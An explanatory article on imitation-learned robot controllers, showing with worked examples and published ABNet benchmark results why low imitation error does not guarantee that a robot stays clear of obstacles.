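# Accuracy versus safety in robot controllers trained by imitation

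## Imitation learning, test error and safety constraints

When two robot controllers learn from the same expert, the one that copies the expert more closely can be the one that hits an obstacle. In an obstacle-avoidance test in *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024), the network with the lowest error against its expert was among those that broke the safety constraint.

In imitation learning, a robot learns a skill from examples of a person or program performing it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the reasons engineers choose it over the alternatives. Demonstrating a task is often simpler than specifying an action by hand for every possible state, which is laborious and sometimes intractable. Writing down a reward for the robot to maximise is also hard, and the robot may maximise it in ways nobody wanted. Reinforcement learning, where the robot improves by trial and error,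 needs exploration that can be costly or unsafe.

### Policies, experts and behaviour cloning

A policy is the function that turns what the robot observes into an action. For a small wheeled robot, the observation might be its position, heading, speed and goal, and the action might be a turn rate and an acceleration. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the function, typically the weights of a neural network.

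An end-to-end controller is a policy in which a single network maps sensor data to commands, without separate modules for perception and planning. In the driving experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the network takes a front-camera image of 45 by 155 pixels and outputs a steering rate and an acceleration.

The expert is the person or algorithm whose actions the policy copies, and it is often another controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the case of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of future motion and applies the start of the plan. A sophisticated controller of this type can need a lot of computation, so engineers run it offline, record its inputs and outputs, and train a network to approximate it. Xiao and colleagues used two algorithms as experts in their wheeled-vehicle tests, an optimiser with the obstacle constraint written into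 it and a model predictive controller for a car.

A demonstration is a recording of what the robot observed and what the expert did at each moment. The wheeled-robot dataset held 100 demonstrations of 137 moments each, and the driving dataset held about 400,000 pairs of images and commands.

Behaviour cloning trains the policy on these pairs by supervised learning. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a loss (a number that grows with the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's), and uses an optimiser to adjust $\theta$ until the loss is small. Inverse reinforcement learning, the other main family of methods, uses the demonstrations to infer a reward and then trains a policy to maximise it.

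### Mean squared error, by hand

When actions are continuous quantities such as turn rates, a common loss is the mean squared error, or MSE. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that navigate among people, uses it in this form, written here for $N$ recorded moments:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2$$

The robot observed $x_i$, the expert took the action $u_i$, and the policy would have taken $\pi_\theta(x_i)$. If the action has several components, the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding components.

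If the expert's turn rates at three moments were 0.0, 0.2 and 0.5 radians per second and the policy outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The MSE is the mean of their squares, 0.01, 0 and 0.04, which is about 0.017. Its square root, about 0.13 radians per second, is easier to read because it has the same units as the command.

Squaring penalises large errors more heavily, so a gap of 0.2 adds four times as much to the score as a gap of 0.1. It also discards the sign, so turning too far left adds as much as turning too far right by the same amount, whichever side the obstacle is on.

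A large network can memorise its training demonstrations, so its error on them is a poor measure of how well it imitates demonstrations it hasn't seen. Engineers therefore set some demonstrations aside and compute the error on those, which is called the imitation error. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, held back 25 of 225 demonstrations for this purpose.

Published figures are not always comparable. Cowling averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, put a factor of one half in front of the mean, which would turn the 0.017 above into 0.008 without changing which policy has the lower error. A bigger problem is that "validation loss", the usual name for the training loss on held-out data, may not measure actions at all. Diffusion policies, for example,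 learn to remove noise that the training procedure has added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this. To get an error in the actions, Cowling had to run each policy as it runs on the robot and compare its output with the demonstration.

### Scoring on recorded states and letting the policy drive

Held-out scoring uses a fixed record of past behaviour. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes an evaluator stepping through this record and penalising the robot for each departure from it. The policy's actions don't affect what it observes next, so if it steers badly at one moment, it still receives the observation that followed the expert's good steering.

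In a closed-loop run, the policy's actions drive the robot and so determine what it observes next. In the driving tests by Xiao and colleagues, a simulator produces the view from the front of the car, the network turns that image into a command, and the command moves the virtual car. The simulator then produces the view from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. The researchers made 100 such runs, placing the obstacle at random between 0.1 and 1.5 metres to either side of the reference line.

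A policy that drifts towards the edge of the road in such a run will receive images from a position where the expert may never have gone. This mismatch between the training data and what the policy receives in use is called covariate shift. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list what recorded data cannot capture: how the robot's actions change its situation, how errors accumulate, whether the robot recovers, and what happens on physical contact. They conclude that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop.

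Engineers keep using held-out error because it is easy to measure. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) reports on a robot competition for vision–language–action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Each team got only a few tries per day on the real robot, and each try required resetting objects and sometimes dealing with faults. One team chose among saved versions of its network by how well they predicted held-out actions. It found this score useful for spotting overfitting, but an imperfect guide to success on the robot.

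### The safety margin

Safety needs its own number. The standard way to get one is to write a function $b(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or more when the constraint holds and negative when the robot violates it. For a circular obstacle with centre $(x_0, y_0)$ and radius $R$, and a robot at position $(p_x, p_y)$, Xiao and colleagues use the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius:

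$$b(x) = (p_x - x_0)^2 + (p_y - y_0)^2 - R^2 \ge 0$$

The value of $b(x)$ is the safety margin. With this formula it comes out in squared-distance units, which makes it easy to misread. Some worked values, with distances in metres:

| Obstacle radius | Distance to centre | Safety margin | Distance to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.25 m² | 0.5 m outside |
| 4 m | 4.5 m | 4.25 m² | 0.5 m outside |
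| 1 m | 1.0 m | 0 m² | on the edge |
| 1 m | 0.8 m | −0.36 m² | 0.2 m inside |

The top two robots are equally far from their obstacles, yet one margin is more than three times the other. The distance to the obstacle's edge is $\sqrt{b + R^2} - R$, where $b$ is the margin and $R$ is the obstacle's radius. Without $R$, a margin shows only whether the robot was inside or outside the obstacle, so margins from tests with obstacles of different sizes should not be ranked together. The margin is lowest at the obstacle's centre, where it equals $-R^2$.

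The same formula works for other robots once the designer chooses which point to protect and how large to make the circle. For a two-link arm, Xiao and colleagues compute the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles and constrain only the tip, because in their set-up the links avoid the obstacle whenever the tip does. For the car, they measure position along and across the lane and choose $R$ large enough that the car cannot hit the obstacle while it satisfies the constraint. A negative margin there means the car entered the circle, whether or not it hit the obstacle. A robot with several obstacles has several functions $b_1, b_2, \dots$, and must keep them all at zero or above. Anything the designer left out, such as a wall or a person walking by, has no effect on the margin.

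### An average and a minimum

Imitation error is a mean. Behaviour cloning minimises its loss "in expectation", in the words of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), which is to say on average over the demonstrations. Safety depends on the worst moment of a run, since a robot that stays clear for 136 moments and strikes the obstacle at the 137th has still struck it. Xiao and colleagues accordingly take the smallest margin within each run, and then the smallest of those over all $K = 100$ runs:

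$$\text{worst-case margin} = \min_{k = 1, \dots, K}\ \min_{t}\ b(x_k(t))$$

where $x_k(t)$ is the state at time $t$ in run $k$. Suppose 99 runs each come no closer than a margin of 2 m² and one run dips to −0.3 m². The mean of the 100 minima is 1.98 m², which looks comfortable. The worst-case margin is −0.3 m², and it records the violation.

The three turn rates from earlier show how the two scores can rank policies differently. The policy with gaps of 0.1, 0 and −0.2 had an MSE of 0.017. A second policy that is off by 0.15 every time has an MSE of 0.0225, so it ranks lower. But the first policy has the largest single gap, which occurs when the expert was turning hardest. If the expert was turning hard because an obstacle was close, the first policy is more dangerous despite its better score, because the MSE doesn't take the obstacle's position into account.

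The two scores also use different states: imitation error compares actions at states the expert visited, while the margin is computed at states the policy reached. The policy's action does not appear in $b(x)$, so it affects the margin only by moving the robot. Extra held-out demonstrations make the mean imitation error less variable, but extra runs can only lower the worst-case margin or leave it unchanged. A given worst-case margin is therefore weaker evidence of safety if it comes from 100 runs than from 10,000.

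### The problem the engineer wants to solve

Someone building such a controller wants it to resemble the expert as closely as possible without ever breaking the constraint. In symbols, following the formulation of Xiao and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi^*(x), \pi_\theta(x, z))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_j(x(t)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and all } t$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $z$ is the sensor reading (such as an image), $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The constraint is difficult to check because the states $x(t)$ are those the robot passes through under the policy's control. Checking it requires either a model of how the robot moves or the robot itself, whereas the loss can be computed from recorded pairs alone.

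Plain behaviour cloning solves only the first half. Its loss does not contain $b$, so any safety has to come from the expert's example. Cao and Borrelli explicitly allow demonstrations to include unsafe actions, and a policy that copies those perfectly has zero imitation error but is unsafe. Even a careful expert does not guarantee a safe policy. The wheeled robot's expert chose every action under the obstacle constraint, but the plain networks trained on those actions still violated it.

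Cao and Borrelli minimise the squared error over those parameters for which the policy's action is safe at every state in the training set. An optimiser can handle this constraint because the training states are known. Cao and Borrelli note that safety in closed loop requires more: the robot must start in a state from which it can remain safe, and the policy must choose a safe action at every state it visits, including states absent from the data. The barrier condition, an inequality that a controller can check for each action, is one way to pursue this full requirement.

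### Three meanings of "accuracy"

Claims about accurate controllers are hard to weigh partly because the word covers three measurements.

- Closeness to the expert's actions. This is what imitation error measures. It can be harsh on a good policy: Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that a robot can grasp by the handle or by the rim. If the expert took the handle, a policy that goes for the rim scores badly and may still pick up the cup.
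- Closeness to a reference path. Control engineers call this tracking accuracy, and measure how far the robot strays from the route it should follow. A robot can track perfectly and still collide, if the route runs too close to an obstacle.
- Success at the task. The cup is on the shelf, or the car has passed the parked vehicle. The number depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. Gao and colleagues point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt, and that time limits and human help need stating too. A car that clips an obstacle and carries on to its destination has succeeded, unless the definition rules that out.

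Only closeness to the expert's actions can be measured from recorded data alone. Measuring tracking accuracy or task success requires a closed-loop run, and neither can substitute for the safety margin. For example, a robot that stops in front of an obstacle and stays there keeps a positive margin but fails its task. Some benchmarks therefore report these quantities separately. One of them, safe-control-gym, which Gao and colleagues cite, measures both tracking accuracy and constraint violations for a pole balanced on a cart and for a small four-rotor drone.

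## What benchmarks show in obstacle avoidance, manipulation and driving

Xiao and colleagues tested nine controllers on each of three simulated tasks. A wheeled robot drives to a goal past a round obstacle, a two-link arm moves an object past another obstacle, and a car with a front camera must pass a parked vehicle. For the wheeled robot and the arm, they published both an error score and a worst-case safety margin, and the two are almost unrelated in both tasks.

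The numbers that follow come from the 2024 preprint and describe an earlier design of ABNet. For the version at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Xiao and colleagues kept the three tasks but replaced the numerical solver in ABNet's safety calculation with an explicit formula.

### Robots, networks and noise

| | Wheeled robot | Two-link arm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Position, heading, speed, goal | Joint angles and speeds, goal | Front-camera image |
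| Output | Turn rate, acceleration | Angular acceleration of each joint | Steering rate, acceleration |
| Expert | Optimiser with the obstacle constraint | Optimiser with the obstacle constraint | Model predictive controller |
| Training data | 100 demonstrations of 137 moments | 1,000 demonstrations of about 350 moments | About 400,000 image–command pairs |
| Plain network | 3 hidden layers, about 6,000 weights | 6 hidden layers, about 89,000 weights | 5 convolutional layers, a recurrent layer, fully connected layers |
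| Time to train ABNet | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15 hours |
| Noise in testing | 10% of the input's magnitude | 10% of the input's magnitude | 50% of the image values, in a separate test |

The networks are small, and all were trained on a single graphics card. The experts for the arm and the wheeled robot both obeyed the obstacle constraint, so their demonstrations contained no violations to copy. After training, each controller made 100 closed-loop runs per task.

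The nine controllers fall into a few types:

- A plain network turns its input into an action with no safety calculation.
- Dropout averaging (Monte Carlo dropout) runs a plain network many times, each time with a random part of it switched off, and averages the outputs.
- A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several plain networks, each with its own training run.
- DFB, short for "deep forward and backward", ends in a safety layer. This last layer computes an action close to the one the network proposes, subject to a barrier condition. Training cannot adjust the condition's parameters.
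- BarrierNet has a similar layer, but training does adjust the parameters.
- Merged BarrierNets combine several BarrierNets by a statistical smoothing method. No proof of safety covers the combined action.
- ABNet takes a weighted average of several BarrierNet "heads", with weights that add up to one. A proof of safety does cover this average. The researchers tested three versions per task.

### What the columns measure

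Besides the worst-case margin, Xiao and colleagues report conservativeness, the mean of each run's smallest margin. They want this number to be positive but low, because a robot that stays very far from the obstacle wastes effort. A third measure, of how much the commands vary, is the largest standard deviation of a command across the runs at any moment.

They give formulas for all three but describe the MSE only as the "mean square error of the model testing", so it is unclear whether they measured it on recorded states or during runs. The caption over the wheeled robot's results refers to closed-loop testing under noisy input, which suggests they measured it during runs. But the text calls the same numbers "testing errors", and the networks were trained to minimise an MSE, which suggests the usual score on held-out data.

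If the score was calculated on recorded states, it is the imitation error. If it was calculated on the policy's own runs, it must compare the policy's actions with expert actions after the two had gone to different places, so any drift off course would add to the error. In both cases, a low score means the policy's actions were close to the expert's. But these tables test whether an engineer could have predicted the violations before letting the policy drive only if the score comes from recorded states.

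### The wheeled robot

| Controller | MSE | Worst-case margin | Mean of each run's smallest margin | Turn-rate variation | Safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout averaging | 0.004 ± 0.001 | −2.087 | −1.341 ± 0.824 | 0.041 | No |
| Plain network | 0.007 ± 0.004 | −14.140 | −2.976 ± 3.770 | 0.063 | No |
| Merged BarrierNets | 0.008 ± 0.004 | 5.988 | 8.573 ± 1.738 | 0.054 | No |
| ABNet, 10 heads | 0.008 ± 0.005 | 12.639 | 13.887 ± 1.323 | 0.049 | Yes |
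| ABNet, 10 heads trained separately | 0.011 ± 0.007 | 5.731 | 6.269 ± 0.319 | 0.065 | Yes |
| ABNet, 100 heads | 0.012 ± 0.006 | 10.122 | 11.729 ± 0.816 | 0.049 | Yes |
| DFB | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 36.659 | 47.810 ± 4.377 | 0.062 | Yes |
| BarrierNet | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 5.045 | 7.966 ± 1.287 | 0.074 | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | 0.080 ± 0.006 | −35.130 | −3.176 ± 4.299 | 0.032 | No |

The two controllers with the lowest error both entered the obstacle, as did the deep ensemble, which had the highest error. The six controllers with barrier conditions stayed outside it in every run. The rank correlation between error and worst-case margin across the nine controllers is about −0.03, where 1 would mean that lower error always went with a better margin and 0 means no relation. Nine controllers are too few to estimate a correlation well, but an engineer choosing among them by MSE alone would have picked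 one that enters the obstacle.

The −2.087 could in principle reflect one unlucky run out of 100. The mean of the smallest margins rules that out. When the mean $m$ is negative and the standard deviation is $s$, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the share of runs that can have stayed at zero or above:

$$\text{share of runs that stayed clear} \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2} = \frac{0.824^2}{0.824^2 + 1.341^2} \approx 0.27$$

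At least 73 of the 100 runs with dropout averaging therefore entered the obstacle. The same calculation gives at least 39 runs for the plain network and at least 36 for the ensemble.

The controller with dropout averaging was the most accurate, but it entered the obstacle slightly in most runs. No margin can be lower than $-R^2$, so the ensemble's −35.130 implies an obstacle radius of at least 5.93. If every controller faced the same obstacle, a margin of −2.087 puts the robot at most 0.18 inside its edge, in the simulation's unit of length. The plain network went up to 1.35 inside. With a real robot and a solid obstacle, even a slight violation would be a collision, though a somewhat larger obstacle radius in the expert's constraint might have prevented many of the violations.

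The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and safety is weak, although Xiao and colleagues suggest one when they comment that dropout averaging achieves the best performance "at the cost of safety". The errors of dropout averaging and BarrierNet, 0.004 and 0.014, clearly differ. Most of the other differences are small next to the ± figures on the MSE, and the researchers don't explain what those figures represent. The error range for the ten-head ABNet overlaps with that of every controller except the ensemble. The ten-head ABNet and the plain network can still be compared on safety because their errors are practically equal, at 0.008 and 0.007, and their worst-case margins are +12.639 and −14.140.

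The ensemble's error was 20 times that of dropout averaging, and its worst run went far deeper into the obstacle, so low error isn't what causes violations. Among the three controllers without a barrier condition, a higher error went with a deeper violation. The ensemble's turn rate also varied less from run to run than any other controller's, so steady commands were not a sign of safety.

The ensemble's error is also strangely high. When several networks receive the same inputs, the MSE of their averaged output can't exceed the average of their individual MSEs. The members of this ensemble would therefore need an average error of at least 0.080, although a single plain network scored 0.007. Perhaps the members trained badly, or perhaps the researchers did measure the error during runs, where each controller reaches different states and the rule no longer applies. They say merging improves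 the MSE but don't discuss this exception.

DFB and BarrierNet have nearly the same error, 0.013 and 0.014, but DFB stays about five times as far from the obstacle. With a radius of 5.93, their mean smallest margins of 47.810 and 7.966 correspond to clearances of about 3.2 and 0.64. The error score is therefore a poor guide to the path the robot will take. Xiao and colleagues attribute DFB's caution to barrier conditions that training cannot adjust.

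### The two-link arm

| Controller | MSE (×10⁻⁴) | Worst-case margin | Mean of each run's smallest margin | Safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged BarrierNets | 0.52 ± 0.32 | 0.206 | 0.346 ± 0.098 | No |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained separately | 0.59 ± 0.55 | 0.233 | 0.570 ± 0.360 | Yes |
| Dropout averaging | 1.1 ± 0.73 | −11.827 | 0.162 ± 2.085 | No |
| ABNet, 100 heads | 1.1 ± 0.44 | 0.053 | 0.123 ± 0.177 | Yes |
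| ABNet, 10 heads | 1.2 ± 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.272 ± 0.443 | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | 1.3 ± 0.85 | −11.381 | −0.958 ± 1.875 | No |
| BarrierNet | 2.3 ± 1.2 | 0.147 | 0.745 ± 0.505 | Yes |
| Plain network | 3.6 ± 1.7 | −11.027 | −1.082 ± 2.992 | No |
| DFB | 8.7 ± 1.9 | 2.905 | 6.023 ± 3.110 | Yes |

The most accurate controllers on this task were also safe. Merged BarrierNets had the lowest error and never entered the obstacle, although no proof guarantees their safety. The ABNet with separately trained heads had only slightly higher error and does have such a proof. BarrierNet also had a lower error than the plain network. These results show that building in the constraint does not always reduce accuracy.

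Error still did not distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. Dropout averaging and the 100-head ABNet have the same MSE, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, but their worst-case margins are −11.827 and +0.053, respectively. DFB has by far the highest error and the best margin. The rank correlation between error and worst-case margin is about +0.03, again close to zero.

Merging is a useful test because it changes a controller's accuracy but not its type. Dropout averaging cut the plain network's error relative to the expert's actions from 3.6 to 1.1, but its worst-case margin fell from −11.027 to −11.827. Merging several BarrierNets cut the error by more than three quarters, and the margin stayed positive. These gains in accuracy had little effect on whether the arm hit the obstacle, which depended on the barrier condition.

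With dropout averaging, the mean of the arm's smallest margins is positive, at 0.162. The arm may typically clear the obstacle, but in at least one run its tip went deep inside. On the wheeled robot, the same technique produced many shallow violations, so the kind of failure seen in one test is a poor guide to the kind that will occur in another.

The safe margins on the arm are also very thin. A margin of −11.827 implies an obstacle radius of at least 3.44. At that radius, the 100-head ABNet's worst-case margin of 0.053 is a clearance of about 0.008, or roughly 0.2% of the radius, and DFB's 2.905 is a clearance of about 0.4. A larger radius would make both clearances smaller. Xiao and colleagues count the 100-head ABNet's low average margin in its favour, as the least conservative of the safe controllers. On a physical arm, a small error in the measured joint angles could eliminate the ABNet's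 worst-case clearance.

Noise complicates this comparison because the researchers added it to every network's input but don't say whether the safety layers computed the margin from the noisy state or the true one. If the layers used the true state, part of their advantage over the plain networks comes from having better information. The researchers say that ABNet depends on accurate knowledge of the robot's state.

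### The car

The driving results don't include MSE, so they can't show whether accurate imitators drove safely. But they show that a controller can avoid crashing by failing at its task. In the table below, "neither" is the share of runs that ended without a crash or a successful pass.

| Controller | Crashed | Passed | Neither | Worst-case margin | Crashed, 50% noise | Passed, 50% noise | Worst-case margin, 50% noise |
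|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6% | 94% | 0% | −60.297 | 31% | 69% | −59.455 |
| Dropout averaging | 8% | 92% | 0% | −60.566 | 28% | 72% | −58.405 |
| Deep ensemble | 9% | 91% | 0% | −60.572 | 27% | 73% | −60.267 |
| DFB | 4% | 39% | 57% | −18.114 | 1% | 37% | −13.281 |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 64% | −16.694 | 23% | 37% | −45.415 |
| Merged BarrierNets | 2% | 35% | 63% | −23.252 | 24% | 39% | −44.634 |
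| ABNet, same image for all heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.455 | 0% | 100% | 4.268 |
| ABNet, different parts of the image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.198 | 0% | 100% | 5.986 |
| ABNet, both of these combined | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.221 | 0% | 100% | 4.118 |

BarrierNet crashed in 3% of runs and the plain network in 6%. But BarrierNet got past the parked vehicle in only 33 runs, and in 64 it neither passed nor crashed. According to Xiao and colleagues, BarrierNet and DFB had learned to brake hard near the obstacle instead of steering round it, and the car got stuck. BarrierNet had one crash for every 11 successful passes, and the plain network had one for every 16. On those figures, a buyer who wants a car that gets past obstacles could reasonably prefer the plain network, while one who cares only about crashes would prefer BarrierNet. ABNet would suit both buyers better, because it passed every time without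 a crash.

ABNet's commands were also steadier. Its steering command varied by at most 0.168 across runs, compared with 0.724 for BarrierNet. The researchers report that ABNet learned to steer around the obstacle without stopping. One version of ABNet gives each head a different part of the image, such as the left or right lane boundary.

#### Negative margins despite a proof

DFB and BarrierNet both have safety proofs, but their worst-case margins on this task are negative. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the car and assume that the equations of motion are right, that the controller knows the car's state, and that the barrier condition holds at every instant. A car that works from camera images and updates its commands at intervals may not meet those assumptions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the negative margins to violations between commands, which they say became serious because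 the networks had learned bad parameters for the barrier condition. That explanation fits BarrierNet better than DFB, whose parameters they elsewhere describe as fixed.

Most runs with a negative margin did not end in a crash. The smallest margin in each of BarrierNet's 100 runs averaged −4.882, with a standard deviation of 4.817. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 51 of those runs must have had a negative margin, meaning the car entered the protected circle, but only three crashed. A car that brakes late can stop inside the circle without touching the obstacle.

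The driving margins are hard to convert into metres because Xiao and colleagues don't give the radius of the circle used to compute them. The lowest margin, −60.572, implies a radius of at least 7.78 metres, so a car with a positive margin must pass at least that far to the side of the circle's centre. The parked vehicles stood no more than 1.5 metres from the reference line, so every ABNet run would have had to swing more than six metres off that line, which is unlikely. Perhaps the circle was not centred on the parked vehicle, or its radius changed between runs. The sign of these margins is therefore more informative than their size.

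#### Driving with a noisy camera

The separate robustness test added random noise, at 50% of the image values, to the entire camera image. The plain network's crash rate rose from 6% to 31%. BarrierNet's rose from 3% to 23%, which removed most of its advantage, while its passing rate barely changed. Many runs that had ended with a stationary car now ended in a crash. Heavy noise makes it harder for the controller to notice the obstacle in time to stop.

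DFB, which has fixed parameters, crashed in only 1% of the noisy runs. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that BarrierNet's weakness was its badly trained barrier parameters. This reading is plausible, although DFB got past the obstacle in only 37% of runs. The three ABNets again got past it every time without crashing.

The worst-case margins of all three ABNets went up when the researchers added noise, in one case from 1.455 to 4.268. This is probably because the minimum over 100 runs with randomly placed obstacles varies by a few units from one batch to the next, not because noise in the camera image made the car drive more safely. Ranking the ABNet versions by these margins would therefore be a mistake.

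The crash rates are similarly uncertain, since a controller with no crashes in 100 runs could still have a true crash rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Without noise, the difference between ABNet's zero crashes and BarrierNet's three could therefore be chance. The gap in passing rates, 100% against 33%, and the gap in crashes under noise are both far too large to be chance.

### How far the results carry

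All of these tests took place in simulation. The driving simulator, VISTA, generates its camera views from real driving data. Xiao and colleagues note that policies trained with this method have transferred to a full-size car, but they report no such test for these nine controllers. For the wheeled robot and the arm, they give one set of equations of motion each, so the safety layers probably had a perfect model of the robot they controlled. No designer has the exact equations for a real robot, which slips and wears.

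The obstacles were also simple. The only constraint in each task was a single circle, with no lane edges, joint limits or moving people. This matters a good deal for the safety layers, because one circle leaves many safe actions to choose from, while several constraints at once may leave none. It matters less for the plain networks, which don't use the constraint.

Wei Xiao, Tsun-Hsuan Wang and Daniela Rus, who wrote the preprint, were testing their own method. They had earlier helped develop BarrierNet, so two of the main methods compared come from the same group. They don't say how many times they trained each controller or how much effort went into tuning the ones they compared with their own. In their conference summary, they call the work "a first step".

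Later results from an overlapping team show how much the rates depend on the set-up. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) applied several constraints at once in *PoSafeNet*. The plain network crashed in 85% of driving runs, compared with 6% in the earlier tests, and an ABNet that also had to keep to its lane crashed in 75%. The plain network also broke the obstacle constraint in all three of their tasks.

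## Why a small average error can end in a collision

When a robot hits an obstacle, the engineer learns that something failed, but not what. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the movement may come too late. A policy with a low imitation error can hit an obstacle for at least five reasons. More demonstrations help with only some of them, so it is worth finding the cause before collecting more.

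### Squared error ignores direction

A cart is 10 m from a wall and moving at 4 m/s. If it brakes at a constant rate $a$, it needs $v^2/2a = 8/a$ metres to stop, so it must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder. The expert brakes at 0.82 m/s². Two policies copy it imperfectly:

| | Braking rate | Squared error | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.82 m/s² | 0 | 9.76 m | Stops 0.24 m short |
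| Policy A | 0.79 m/s² | 0.0009 | 10.13 m | Hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s |
| Policy B | 0.92 m/s² | 0.01 | 8.70 m | Stops 1.30 m short |

Policy B's squared error is eleven times policy A's, but only policy A crashes. The cart stops safely at any braking rate above 0.8 and collides at any rate below it. Squared error treats deviations above and below the expert's rate of 0.82 the same. But braking more than 0.02 below that rate causes a collision, while braking above it only makes the cart stop early.

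Suppose a policy's braking rate varies from run to run, following a normal distribution around the expert's 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its MSE is 0.0009, and it hits the wall in about 25% of runs. Adding 0.08 to every command cuts the collision rate to about one run in 2,300 but raises the MSE eightfold, to 0.0073. Tuning this policy for the lowest MSE would therefore remove the extra braking that prevents most of the collisions.

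Errors that persist through a run cause most of the collisions. If the same policy drew a new error ten times a second, its MSE would still be 0.0009, but the errors would largely cancel over the five seconds of braking. The average braking rate, weighted by the distance covered at each step, would vary by about 0.005, and a shortfall of 0.02 would be very rare.

An engineer can check for this cause by keeping the sign of each error and counting how many errors point towards the obstacle. The typical symptom is a small safety violation that recurs across many closed-loop runs. The controller with dropout averaging in Xiao and colleagues' wheeled-robot test behaved this way, although their published figures don't show whether its errors pointed towards the obstacle.

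### Averages hide rare moments

One policy is off by 0.10 on every step, so its MSE is 0.0100. Another is off by 0.09 on 99% of steps and by 0.40 on the remaining 1%:

$$0.99 \times 0.09^2 + 0.01 \times 0.40^2 \approx 0.0096$$

The second policy scores better, even though its worst errors are four times as large. In general, multiplying the error by $k$ on a share $p$ of the steps multiplies the MSE by $1 + p(k^2 - 1)$. Tripling the error on 1% of steps therefore raises the MSE by only 8%.

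The policy is likely to make its largest errors close to obstacles, where the robot has the least room, so they matter more than they would at random moments. The robot spends most of its time in open space, where the right action changes slowly and the data contains many examples of it. Close to an obstacle, the expert's action changes quickly and there are few examples to learn from.

The cart example shows that a policy with a very small average error can still crash. Suppose a recording lasts 100 seconds, with ten commands per second, and the cart cruises for most of that time and brakes at the end. A policy copies 999 of the 1,000 commands exactly but starts to brake one step late. That single error of 0.82 gives an MSE of $0.82^2/1000 \approx 0.0007$. During the tenth of a second before it brakes, the cart travels 0.4 m, which is more than the expert's clearance of 0.24 m, so it hits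 the wall at about 0.5 m/s.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this as a general tension between control engineering and machine learning. Control engineers often require a controller to work well for every possible input, while machine learning researchers accept good average performance on the inputs that actually occur, because the stricter standard is out of reach in problems with many dimensions.

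An engineer can sort the held-out steps by the expert's safety margin and compute the error separately for the 1% closest to the boundary. If that error is much larger than the overall error, the average understates how inaccurate the controller is near the boundary. The estimate will be rough because 25 held-out demonstrations of 137 steps each contain only 34 such steps, and many of them may come from the same few demonstrations.

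### Averaging two valid routes

An obstacle stands straight ahead. In half of the demonstrations the expert passes it on the left, with a turn rate of −0.4 radians per second, and in the other half on the right, with +0.4. A policy that outputs a single action $a$ for this state has an MSE of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + 0.4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0.4)^2 = a^2 + 0.16$$

The MSE is lowest, at 0.16, when $a = 0$, an action that the expert never took and that sends the robot straight into the obstacle. A policy that always goes left never hits anything, but its MSE is 0.32. A policy that picks a side at random, as the expert seems to, has the same MSE of 0.32.

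Even an expert that always gives the same command in the same state can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose an optimiser passes an obstacle on the left whenever the robot starts left of the centreline, and on the right otherwise. Its command jumps by 0.8 radians per second as the starting position crosses the line, but a network's output usually changes more gradually. If the output can change by at most 4 radians per second for each metre of position, the jump is spread over a band at least 0.2 m wide, in which the policy turns too weakly in either direction.

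Averaging can be recognised from the training error and the policy's outputs. The error stops falling at a level that neither more training nor more data can lower, and most of the remaining error comes from a small set of states. In those states, the recorded actions form two clusters and the policy's output lies between them.

Researchers once thought generative policies do well mainly because they avoid this problem. A generative policy, such as a diffusion policy, learns a distribution over actions and draws one from it, so it can choose left or right without averaging them. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks by comparing generative policies with regression policies, which output one action and train on squared error, using the same network architectures for both. The regression policies did about as well on most tasks. They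 fell more than 5% behind only on a few high-precision tasks, such as inserting one part into another.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the generative policy's samples split into two clusters when a robot pushing a T-shaped block could equally well go left or right. Even at those positions, the samples formed a single cluster. When the researchers averaged 64 samples before acting, the success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, and on a task of hanging up a tool it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The drops would have been far larger if averaging had mixed left and right actions.

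In another test, they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a deterministic policy, which always acts the same way in the same state. The generative policies still did better than regression, but their lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from variety in the human data, which would partly support the older explanation.

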